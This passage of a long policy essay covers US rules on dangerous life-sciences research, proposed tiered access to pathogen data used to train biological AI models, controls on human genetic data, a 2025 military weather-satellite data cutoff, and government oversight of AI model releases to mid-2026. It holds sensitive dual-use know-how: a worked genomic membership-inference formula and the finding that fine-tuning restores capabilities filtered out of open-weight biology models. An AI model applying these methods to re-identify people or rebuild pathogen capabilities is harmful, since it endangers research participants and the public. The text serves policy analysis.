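A scientist whose work unexpectedly falls under the prohibition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work does not qualify. The reports would fix one fault of the 2017 framework, but applicants cannot appeal, and the body faces no consequence if it misses its 90-day target.

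Only part of this system was working by late 2026. Agencies were supposed to issue guidance within 120 days, by mid-November, although another passage of the policy allows 180. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for agency guidance in *Immediate*, its list of regulatory changes. It also said that projects NIH had already flagged would remain paused until NIH set its own requirements. There are 40 such projects from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article republished by the Chinese site Huxiu. It is odd that tuberculosis makes up so much of a list meant for the most dangerous experiments, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

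Critics disagree about whether the policy is too loose or too strict. Lipsitch said it could prove to be either, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said it would chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of prohibiting the work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy is deliberately vague. Earlier rules listed particular pathogens, which was clear but missed anything new. The 2026 policy covers work with any agent if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a bad outcome. This catches new threats, but scientists have to guess how a reviewer will judge their work.

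The policy binds only those who take federal money. An institution that receives federal life science funding must examine all its research, including privately funded work, and report risky projects each year. A company with no federal money is encouraged to do the same, but the government says it would need new legislation to stop such work.

### What happened to the publication question

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary of the policy, says the policy is not meant to impede publication. Journals "could consider" reviewing risky papers more closely, but need not. In this respect the policy still matches the advice of 2004.

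The funding terms are less reassuring, because an approved plan may include "information sharing management" and telling a journal about the work before submitting it. The definition of serious harm to society also includes an "information hazard", so an agency could reject an experiment because of what readers might learn from it. A plan that limited what a grantee could publish would be hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive's ban on restricting unclassified fundamental research. Refusing to fund the work would not conflict with that ban, and it is much harder to challenge in court than a ban on publishing, since nobody has a right to a grant.

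Refusing an experiment before it begins improves safety if reviewers choose well, because nothing can leak from an experiment that never happens. But if they refuse one by mistake, there will be no paper to release later.

A different policy leaves the information open but controls a material people need in order to use it. In November 2026, NIH issued guidance requiring its grantees, starting in July 2027, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that meet the government's screening policy. This approach suits sequences that are already public, because no publication rule can recall them.

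### Data that AI models could learn from

The July 2026 policy bans purely computational work only if it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Some scientists want to go further by restricting the data that AI models in biology learn from. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls around a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out a plan for such controls.

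Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, gave a detailed version with five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
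| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Officials approve each use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Officials screen users in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would mostly work in "trusted research environments", sending their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and taking away only results that someone had checked. *Bioinfohazards*, the Cognitive Revolution's page for an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the share of biological data that would be restricted at about 1 percent. The rules would apply only to newly created data.

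The plan addresses several complaints from earlier cases. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules that bind companies as well as grantees. Researchers would get decisions on a guaranteed timetable and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues took these points partly from NIH's controlled access to human genetic data, where scientists had waited months for decisions they could hardly contest. However, the plan sets no general end date for restrictions.

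The proposal departs from the advice of 2004 because AI has changed the risk. A sequence used to help only someone with the training to interpret it. A model that has learned from many sequences and laboratory measurements could do part of that interpretation for a less skilled user. The evidence for this comes from two models whose developers left out viral data. ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins, and Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, was trained without viruses that infect complex organisms. Leaving out the data made both models noticeably worse at tasks involving the missing viruses.

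### Objections

The most practical objection concerns outbreaks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, applied the plan to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on January 10, and vaccine makers were using it and related data to choose designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early work on how the virus enters human cells might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The plan would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel would have had to recognise one before anybody knew how serious it was. The essay was otherwise favourable to the proposal. One remedy would be to keep data on any virus newly found in patients open during an emergency until the board decides to restrict them.

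It is also hard to know which data matter. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially useful to a model. They acknowledged that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will grow, and that their levels would need revision if this became general. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether limits on data about human pathogens would be enough. If they were not, the restricted share would grow well beyond 1 percent and hinder ordinary research more. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since a foreign database could publish what an American one withheld.

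Leaving data out of training avoids these disputes because a developer can do it without restricting anyone else's access. It is a weaker safeguard for an open-weight model, which anyone can train further. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it recovered part of the missing ability. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise found such filtering effective and selective in protein models, but not necessarily durable. Limits on new data would not prevent further training on viruses whose sequences are already public. They could matter more for laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet, because these are expensive to produce and an outsider could not simply download them.

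## Human genetic data since 2008

The proposed limits on pathogen data borrow from a system that NIH already runs for human genetic data. NIH built it to protect the privacy of people who volunteer for research. Since 2024 the US government has also used it to keep the data from China and five other countries.

### Open release and the 2008 finding

In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed in Bermuda to post new DNA sequences online, preferably within 24 hours. The project finished in 2003 with all its data in public databases, free for anyone to use or share, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The sequence combined DNA from several anonymous donors, so it revealed little about any one person.

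The next generation of studies compared thousands of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points where human DNA commonly varies. From January 2008, NIH released individual records from these studies only to approved researchers. It kept summary statistics, such as how common each variant was among the patients, public because averages did not seem to reveal anything about a particular person.

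That August, Nils Homer, David Craig and colleagues showed that they could. The team was working on a forensic problem: how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. Its method could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the mixture. A study's summary statistics describe a mixture of the same kind. For each variant, the method calculates:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

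Y is the person's frequency of the variant (0, 0.5 or 1, for zero, one or two copies), P is its frequency in the general population, and M is its frequency in the study. D is positive when the person resembles the study more than the population.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.30 both in the population and among 999 of the 1,000 people in a study. If the remaining participant has two copies, the study's frequency rises to 0.3007, so D is 0.0007. That is too small to show that the person took part, because chance differences between samples of this size are typically about 15 times as large. But chance differences go in both directions and largely cancel out over many variants, while a participant's own contribution always moves the study's frequencies towards their own. The sum of D over hundreds of thousands of variants can therefore show clearly that someone took part.

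To use the method, an attacker must already have the person's genetic data and data from a comparison population of similar ancestry. A participant's close relative may also test positive for membership, and membership is harder to detect in larger studies. But if everyone in the group has schizophrenia, proving that someone belongs to it reveals that person's diagnosis.

NIH, the Wellcome Trust in Britain and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts removed the summary statistics from public view that month. Researchers then had to apply for data they had been able to download freely. In November 2018 NIH reopened the statistics for most studies, but let institutions keep sensitive ones closed. The method still worked, but NIH had concluded that the risk was small compared with the benefit to science and medicine. Doctors, for example, use the variant frequencies in these statistics to judge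 whether a patient's unusual variant is likely to cause disease, because a variant that many healthy people carry probably does not.

Access to individual records stayed restricted, with good reason. GAO cited a 2018 study which projected that 60 percent of searches in large public genetic databases could find a third cousin or closer relative of the person whose DNA was searched. Someone who also knew that person's age and sex could then use the family tree to find their name.

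### How a researcher gets controlled data

The participants' consent largely determines whether NIH puts data in an open or a controlled repository. A researcher who wants controlled data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher describes the project and asks for particular datasets, with the approval of an official at the institution.
2. A data access committee at NIH checks that the project fits what participants agreed to. Some allowed research only on one disease, for instance, or ruled out use by companies. The committee also considers whether the work could lead to discrimination against a group.
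3. The researcher and the institution accept a data use agreement. They may use the data only for the approved project, may not try to identify anyone or share the data with unapproved people, and must report a security breach within 24 hours of discovering it.
4. They must meet a security standard. Since January 2025 this has been NIST SP 800-171, which the government wrote for controlled unclassified information, the tier between open and secret that President Obama's 2010 order created.
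5. Every year the researcher reports on progress and applies again, or closes the project.

The committees received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78 percent of them. They used the same criteria for foreign and American applicants, and approved requests from China at about the same rate as other requests.

### From privacy to national security

US intelligence officials warned publicly in 2021 and 2022 that foreign governments, above all China's, were collecting Americans' genetic data. They feared that a government could combine the data with other records to pressure or recruit American officials, and that Chinese drug companies would profit from American data while China shared little in return. Three experts told GAO that an enemy might use the data to design a pathogen that harms a particular ethnic group. One of them called this futuristic, and NIH noted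 that scientists still debate whether it could happen.

These concerns changed what the controls had to do. Removing names gives participants some privacy, but it does not limit commercial competition, because a drug company does not need to know whose genome it is studying.

China also has strict controls. Under revised rules described in Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026), foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China. They can use it for research only in cooperation with a Chinese institution, and these joint projects need approval from the National Health Commission.

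On February 28, 2024, President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which told the Attorney General to restrict "countries of concern" from obtaining Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The Justice Department named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and its rule took effect on April 8, 2025. The rule defines "bulk" by how many Americans the data cover over a 12-month period:

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
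|---|---|
| Human genome sequences and genetic tests | 100 people |
| Similar large-scale data on proteins, gene activity and chemical changes to DNA | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers, when linked together | 100,000 people |

The thresholds apply even if a company has removed names or encrypted the data. A US company may not knowingly sell bulk data of any of these types to the six countries or to businesses and people subject to their control. For genetic data and the other biological data in the second row, the ban also covers supplier, employment and investment agreements that would give any of these parties access to the data.

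The rule exempts the government's own business and work done under federal grants, so it does not seem to have required NIH to close its repositories. NIH had already begun closing them. In April 2024, after a few requests raised doubts about who was really applying, it told its committees to reject all new requests from countries of concern. NIH said it could not properly vet more than 2,500 such requests a year and would probably have rejected many of them anyway. It also wanted to avoid approving projects it might soon have to stop.

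A year later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on April 2, barred institutions in the six countries from all NIH controlled-access repositories starting April 4. GAO had counted 28 repositories of individual human genetic data that NIH ran or supported, 21 of them restricted. Researchers in the six countries, nearly all of them in China, had made about 3,300 of the access requests in fiscal year 2023.

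Until then, scientists in those countries who were approved before April 2024 could still renew their approval. The 2025 notice made no exception for them, so they had two days' warning that their access would end. It also provided no appeal and no test of whether a particular project posed any risk. NIH could close their accounts, but it could not retrieve data they had already downloaded. Its standard agreement requires users to destroy their copies when a project closes, but NIH largely has to trust them to do it.

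### The draft policy of December 2025

Most of these rules concerned genetic data. NIH (2025) published a draft policy in December that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data from research it supports. Besides genomes, these include measurements of proteins and gene activity, personal health data, individual clinical trial results, and images of the face or head. The last category would cover brain scans, which neuroscientists often share openly after removing the face.

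The draft is stricter than the Justice Department's rule in one respect: it has no minimum number of people, so even a study of 20 volunteers would need controls. Researchers could share the listed data openly only if either participants had explicitly agreed and the institution had found the risk very low, or federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. Data that scientists had already shared could stay open. A repository would have to review each request in advance rather than just register users. It would also have to verify the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the six countries and meet a standard such as NIST SP 800-171.

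NIH argued that one set of rules would protect participants better and spare researchers confusing, overlapping policies. It also cited the executive order, GAO's audit and a 2023 law that required it to consider national security when sharing genetic data. The case for covering more than genomes is that other biological measurements can also be sensitive, and new methods may make it easier to link them to a person.

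The proposal drew 142 responses, which appear in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the security standard heavily burdens institutions, is hard for scientists with few resources to meet, and "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, San Diego, runs large studies whose data thousands of researchers use. Tapert fully supported protecting participants but called a blanket requirement disproportionate, because the standard was written for government information that could affect national security, while most of NIH's controlled data have already had identifying details removed.

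The two sides disagree partly about what the danger is. Removing identifiers considerably reduces the risk that someone will identify a volunteer, so Tapert's objection is a good one if that is the concern. It hardly helps if the concern is that a rival country will build up a large collection of American data, but in that case a rule with no minimum size is hard to justify, since a brain-scan study of 20 people adds almost nothing to such a collection. NIH asked for comments on which types of data to control, and said it might issue guidance listing some that normally need no controls, including the summary statistics it closed to the public in 2008.

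The policy was still not final in mid-November 2026, when Harvard Medical School listed it as under consideration. In September 2025, NIH (2025) issued separate standards, which took effect in stages up to February 2026. They set common access procedures and security requirements for NIH's existing repositories but do not specify which new data must go into them.

### What happens after the data leave

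NIH reviewed what researchers intended to do with the data when they applied, but GAO found that it did much less to check what they actually did. NIH did not routinely check whether researchers encrypted the data or locked up the servers, and did so only when it had reason to suspect a problem. Officials said comprehensive reviews would be difficult because NIH oversees so much genetic research.

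NIH told GAO of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. In seven cases, researchers had used data for work outside their approved request, and in another seven there had been a security breach, such as a compromised server. Ten cases were only failures to cite an NIH database in a paper. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases. It often imposed none on researchers who had reported their own mistake and fixed it quickly, which makes sense because the agency depends on people to report themselves.

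Forty violations in nearly six years is a small number for a system that handles tens of thousands of requests a year. Researchers may be careful, or NIH may miss most violations. GAO recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively, which would help show which explanation is right.

Events in Britain suggest that a custodian can easily miss violations. UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic and health data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. That June, after an investigation, UK Biobank (2026) reported finding three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, without names, and tracing them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes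 that nobody bought the data, but it had to rely heavily on what the institutions involved told it, which it could not verify.

Since 2024 UK Biobank had required most researchers to analyse its data on an online platform instead of downloading them. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results contained individual records. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so the charity was already planning an automated system. That system will also have to handle AI models, because one trained on participants' records might reproduce them.

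Older copies are harder to control. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the change, and about 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Researchers also sometimes post participants' data by accident when they publish their code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone in any country can copy the data.

### Excluding countries or excluding offenders

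UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings. At the British government's request, it also suspended the platform for all researchers worldwide, and planned to reopen it in phases from September, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. Excluding researchers for their conduct is fairer in principle than excluding them by country, because it leaves honest scientists alone. But the bans came only after the data had leaked, and the suspension also cut off thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank also had to act on incomplete evidence. It banned one Beijing hospital because nobody could explain how identifiers from the hospital's own project had appeared in a screenshot, even though a dataset linked to the listing turned out to have come from another group's project.

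Officials said that none of the 40 violations in NIH's own record involved the six countries. This is weak evidence that researchers there behaved well, since NIH learned of violations mainly from researchers' own reports and from whistleblowers. The British case is also weak evidence that they behaved worse than others, because investigators followed the tip to a Chinese website and did not search as hard everywhere else.

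A better reason for a country rule is that even an honest researcher may be unable to keep the data from the state. According to US intelligence officials, Chinese law lets the government compel companies to hand over data they have collected. If it can also compel hospitals and universities, it could obtain the data from a scientist in Shanghai who followed every term of the agreement. A ban based on past conduct cannot prevent this, and NIH would probably never learn of it.

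But NIH's ban is easy to get around because it depends on where an institution is located. Experts told GAO that Chinese businesses use front companies and frequent name changes to hide their origins. American researchers can also send samples abroad. One institution told GAO that some of its federally funded projects bought sequencing services in China, and NIH could not say how many others did the same. NIH issued a separate policy on human samples in September 2025. The ban also has scientific drawbacks. NIH officials told GAO that limits on foreign researchers also burden American ones and can slow discoveries.

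The choice matters less if the data never leave the custodian's computers. Genomics England, a government-owned company, calls its collection "a reading library not a lending library" (*Privacy notice*). Researchers analyse records inside its system, and it admits foreign users only from countries that meet its criteria. NIH's All of Us programme, which offered data on more than 747,000 people by June 2026 (NIH, 2026), also keeps analysis on its own platform. It runs random audits and receives an automatic alert when someone moves a large amount of data. British guidance of July 2026 recommends similar secure environments and controls on international access (Health Research Authority, *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data*, 2026).

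On such a platform, a custodian that checks exports can see much of what users do and cut them off before they take much away. It could then judge foreign researchers by their conduct, with far less risk than if it had sent them the files. The American ban treats both kinds of repository alike. It is easier to defend for data that users download, because NIH cannot track the copies or get them back.

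## Weather data and the military satellite cutoff of 2025

Weather services share observations across borders because no country can forecast well from its own instruments alone. A computer model starts from the state of the atmosphere at one moment and calculates how it will change. Storms can cross an ocean in a few days, so a forecast made on Monday for Friday's weather in France depends on measurements from ships, aircraft and satellites over the Atlantic and North America. A country that withheld its data would make its neighbours' forecasts worse, and its own would get worse if they did the same. Even the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather data during the Cold War.

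### What countries have agreed to share

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, turned this habit into a written policy in 1995. Its Resolution 40 obliges members to share "essential" data without charge or discrimination. This is the data other countries need to protect life and property and to forecast the weather, such as regular surface readings, reports from ships and aircraft, and storm warnings. Members should also share "additional" data, but may limit its commercial re-export. The reason for this exception was commercial. Some European weather services sold their data and did not want foreign companies to resell it, while the United States gave its data away.

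In 2021 the WMO adopted a broader policy that also covers oceans, ice, rivers and space weather. Members must share "core" data free of charge and with no conditions on use. They should share "recommended" data, but may attach conditions to its use. Technical rules approved at the same meeting made the duty more specific. For example, countries should normally have a surface station at least every 200 kilometres, reporting every hour.

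Both policies leave room to withhold data on security grounds, though neither contains a test for doing so. The 1995 resolution recognises governments' right to choose how, and how far, they make data available. It covers satellite data only where the WMO and the satellite's operator have agreed, so it does not automatically cover a military satellite. No court enforces either policy, but the WMO's convention requires a member that cannot carry out such a resolution to tell the organisation why, and whether the problem is temporary.

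### Weather as a wartime secret

Governments have treated weather data as secret when an enemy could use them. In the Second World War, the opposing sides stopped exchanging observations, and US censors restricted weather reports in newspapers and on the radio. The data had military value. In June 1944, German forecasters had few observations from the Atlantic and did not foresee the break in the storms that let the Allies land in Normandy.

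Secrecy also endangered the public. In July 1943 a hurricane hit the Texas coast near Galveston and killed 19 people. Forecasters had few reports of the storm because ships in the Gulf of Mexico kept radio silence to avoid German submarines. Censorship also limited what the public heard about it. The government relaxed its weather censorship later that year.

### How civilians came to depend on a military satellite

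The US military began the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) in the early 1960s, partly to find out where clouds would block the view of its spy satellites. It declassified the program in the early 1970s and began sharing the data with civilian scientists. By 2025 three satellites were still working. The Space Force owned them, NOAA helped to run them, and a Navy forecasting centre in California processed and distributed the data.

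Civilian users particularly valued a sensor that measures microwaves naturally emitted by the Earth and its atmosphere. Ordinary satellite pictures of a hurricane mostly show the tops of its clouds. Microwaves pass through much of the cloud, but heavy rain and ice alter them, so forecasters can see how the storm is organised underneath. For instance, a ring of thunderstorms forming around the centre can signal that the storm is about to strengthen quickly.

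The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *Critical hurricane forecast tool abruptly terminated* (2025) that the three satellites supplied about half of the microwave scans forecasters received. Aircraft can also observe the inside of a storm, but they are available for only about one in three Atlantic hurricane forecasts and almost none in the Pacific. James Franklin, a retired branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Lowry that losing the scans would increase the risk of a "sunrise surprise", when the first daylight pictures show that a storm has become much better organised overnight. Franklin also expected forecasters to misplace the centres of weaker storms by tens of miles, which would make their track forecasts worse.

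The same sensor maps sea ice, which gives off microwaves differently from open water, even through cloud and during the polar night. The polar sea ice record at the University of Colorado's National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) starts in October 1978 and has relied on DMSP satellites since 1987. The military also uses the ice data to plan where to send its ships, according to *US military cuts climate scientists off from vital satellite sea-ice data*.

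### Five days' notice

On June 24, 2025, NSIDC learned that the Defense Department would stop processing and delivering the sensor's data by June 30. *SSMIS Data Discontinuation Affecting Sea Ice Index and Sea Ice CDR* (2025) warned users to expect a gap in NSIDC's sea-ice records. The next day, NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) notified other users that the cutoff would be permanent and would cover all data from the satellites.

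Most users therefore had five days' notice, at the start of hurricane season. NOAA gave them an email address for questions but no way to appeal. Officials at the National Hurricane Center were also surprised, according to Lowry. NIH had given Chinese researchers even less warning that April, but it had at least named the policy behind its decision.

On June 27, NASA asked the military to continue providing the data, and the administration postponed the cutoff to July 31. NOAA's spokesperson confirmed the request to E&E News in *Trump admin extends access to critical DOD weather forecasting dataset* (2025). E&E News reported in *House Dems scrutinize Trump plan to cut off weather data* that Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee proposed an amendment in July to demand information about the decision to end access.

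Senators Hickenlooper and Murkowski (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the Pentagon and NOAA on July 28. They asked why the military was ending distribution of the satellite data, whether it had consulted the National Hurricane Center, and how it had assessed the effect on hurricane warnings.

The next day NOAA announced that distribution would continue, according to Axios' *NOAA will maintain vital satellite data used for hurricane forecasting* (2025). The Navy told Navy Times that it would supply the data until the sensor failed or the program formally ended in September 2026 (Fletcher, 2025).

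Pressure from users almost certainly changed the outcome, and other government agencies probably had the most influence. NASA's request came just before the first extension, and the Navy attributed the reversal to "feedback from government partners". Scientists' protests also mattered. Michigan Public's *In reversal, Defense Department will continue providing crucial satellite weather data* (2025) reports that the first extension followed an outcry from scientists and forecasters. The senators' letter probably mattered less than they later implied, because the reversal came only a day after it. A university laboratory or foreign weather service that depended on the same data but had no ally inside the government would have been much less likely to succeed.

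### What officials said about the reason

Officials and news reports gave several explanations over the five weeks:

| Date | Source | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | NOAA | "Recent service changes" |
| June | Axios, describing the original announcement | Undefined cybersecurity issues |
| July | The Navy | DMSP no longer met its "information technology modernization requirements" |
| July | NOAA | The program's owner was already planning to retire it |
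| After the reversal | The Navy, to Fletcher | The phase-out had been part of a Defense Department modernisation effort |

Good Morning America (2025) quoted the Navy's July explanation. These accounts could all be true, since an old computer system may be insecure, fail a modernisation standard and not seem worth replacing for satellites about to retire. But nobody published a description of the security problem, so outsiders could not judge how serious it was. The senators wrote that the government had provided "no rationale".

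Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration was also seeking large cuts at NOAA and the sensor's sea-ice record is important evidence of climate change. No public document shows that either consideration influenced the decision. NOAA's *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data Distribution Extended Beyond July 31, 2025* (2025) indicates that military users would have kept receiving the data through terminals that pick up signals directly from the satellites. This fits the official account better, because it suggests that the satellites were still useful and the problem was in the Navy centre's processing system. It could also make the decision look unfair, because civilians would have lost data that the military kept.

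None of the explanations was that the data themselves were dangerous, so the case is very different from wartime weather censorship and from satellite companies withholding war images at the government's request. The withholding inequality given earlier is of little help here, because it measures the harm an adversary could do with published information. If the danger is an insecure computer, officials can repair or isolate it, or send the data through another system.

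The Navy evidently had a milder option, since it said that officials had "found a way to meet modernization goals while keeping the data flowing", but it found this option about five weeks after announcing the cutoff. A duty to consider milder measures first, like the one in the procedure for limiting commercial satellites, might have led officials to look for it before they sent the notice. A serious security flaw can justify switching a system off immediately, but the Navy kept distributing the data throughout July, so either the danger was not that urgent or it could be reduced quickly.

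### Data that were open but unreliable

The reversal did not fully restore the service. NOAA told users that support would be on a "best effort" basis, eight hours a day and five days a week, and that they should treat the scans as "data of opportunity". If processing failed on a Friday night, forecasters might have to wait until Monday for someone to fix it.

The service had also begun to get worse before anyone announced a cutoff. NSIDC found gaps in the data starting in late spring 2025, when the Defense Department gave the processing a lower priority, and warned that the gaps might continue until the mission ended. An agency can reduce access to open data by assigning fewer people to the work, without deciding to withhold the data, and a rule that governs only formal restrictions would not cover this.

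### What replaced the data

The military did not retire the satellites in September 2026. President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The act requires the military to keep operating the satellites. Senator John Hickenlooper says it includes his amendment requiring the Pentagon to keep sending the data to researchers for the rest of the satellites' lives. The Space Force has since said it expects the satellites to last until at least 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF to Operate Legacy Weather Sats Until at Least 2028*. They were launched in 2003, 2006 and 2009, each with an expected life of five years.

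The main military replacement for the microwave sensor is a newer satellite, WSF-M. The first one launched in April 2024 and began initial operations a year later. In July 2025 military users were receiving its data, but technicians had not yet connected it to NOAA. The military had planned to finish testing it by September 2025 but has delayed that to early 2027, when a second satellite is also due to launch. A separate series of satellites, for cloud images, was due to begin launching in 2026 or 2027. If DMSP data had stopped in June 2025, civilian forecasters would therefore have lost the old scans before they could rely on the new ones.

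NOAA had played down that risk, calling DMSP "a single dataset in a robust suite" of forecasting tools and saying that a microwave instrument on its own satellites gave the richest and most accurate observations available. That instrument is valuable, but it mainly measures temperature and moisture for computer models. It could not fully replace the frequent, detailed pictures of a storm's structure that Franklin feared losing.

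Sea-ice researchers have a better substitute, a Japanese sensor called AMSR2. It detects the edge of the ice more sharply than the American sensor does, so a direct switch could have made it look as if the amount of ice had changed. NSIDC has since adjusted the Japanese data, starting with data from 2023, to match the older measurements, so the long record can continue when the DMSP satellites fail. The extra time helped because the two sensors could run side by side.

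### Congress and the next satellites

A broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would renew and expand NOAA's research on forecasting. It includes a section on data sharing practices and would give companies more opportunities to supply weather data to the government. The Senate Commerce Committee says it would also modernise radar and satellites. Davidson (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves broad weather forecasting package* that the committee approved the bill by voice vote in March and sent it to the full Senate. But the bill is mainly about NOAA, and the military made the decision to end distribution in 2025.

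In October 2026 Hickenlooper, Murkowski and Senator Angus King sent the Pentagon and NOAA another letter, which has no legal force. It asked the agencies to find and fill gaps in coverage before the old satellites fail, and to consider commercial satellites, according to *Hickenlooper, Murkowski, King Make Bipartisan Push to Protect Integrity of Satellite Weather*.

The defence act gives users firmer protection, but that protection may not last. Hickenlooper's amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), covers only the DMSP satellites already in orbit. It would not oblige the military to share WSF-M data, so civilian forecasters could face another cutoff once the old satellites stop working. The amendment would also have required the Pentagon to brief Congress on any cybersecurity concerns about the systems that process the DMSP data.

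## Government control over AI model releases, 2019 to 2026

The US military could stop sending out data from its weather satellites because it owned them. But private companies build most AI models, and no US statute requires them to get permission before releasing one. Until 2026 the government left release decisions almost entirely to the companies, for both hosted and open-weight models. In June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two hosted models and asked another to delay releasing a third.

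### Release without permission, 2019 to 2025

The first well-known case of a developer withholding a model was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the government was not involved. OpenAI announced the model, which could write several paragraphs of plausible English, in February 2019. It published the weights of only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

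President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10 to the power of 26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to get permission. The order also asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor these models for new dangers but not to restrict them for the time being. It considered how much risk they added beyond what people could already do with hosted models and other technology.

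In January 2025 the department issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The threshold would therefore have risen as better open-weight models were released, much as the satellite tiers change with the foreign market. The rule would not have restricted foreigners' use of a model hosted in the United States. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies were due to comply.

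By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which he did within hours of taking office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). His administration took a hands-off approach for over a year.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the programme had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by mid-June.

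Mythos helped persuade the administration to act. An early draft of its order gave the government 90 days to review a new model, but Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The version he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process:

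1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. NSA's director sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

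Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the 30 days come before release to partners, although news reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. It also pointed out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have exclusive access to the model. The order also does not specify what happens if reviewers find a danger or do not finish in time.

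The administration presented the order as the opposite of top-down regulation. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), said that the government was working "hand-in-hand with American industry" and not picking winners and losers. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them.

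That denial is limited by a later section, which says that the order does not affect agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. As with the 1985 directive on fundamental research, the export rules provided a way around the stated policy, and the government used it ten days after the President signed the order.

### The letter of June 12

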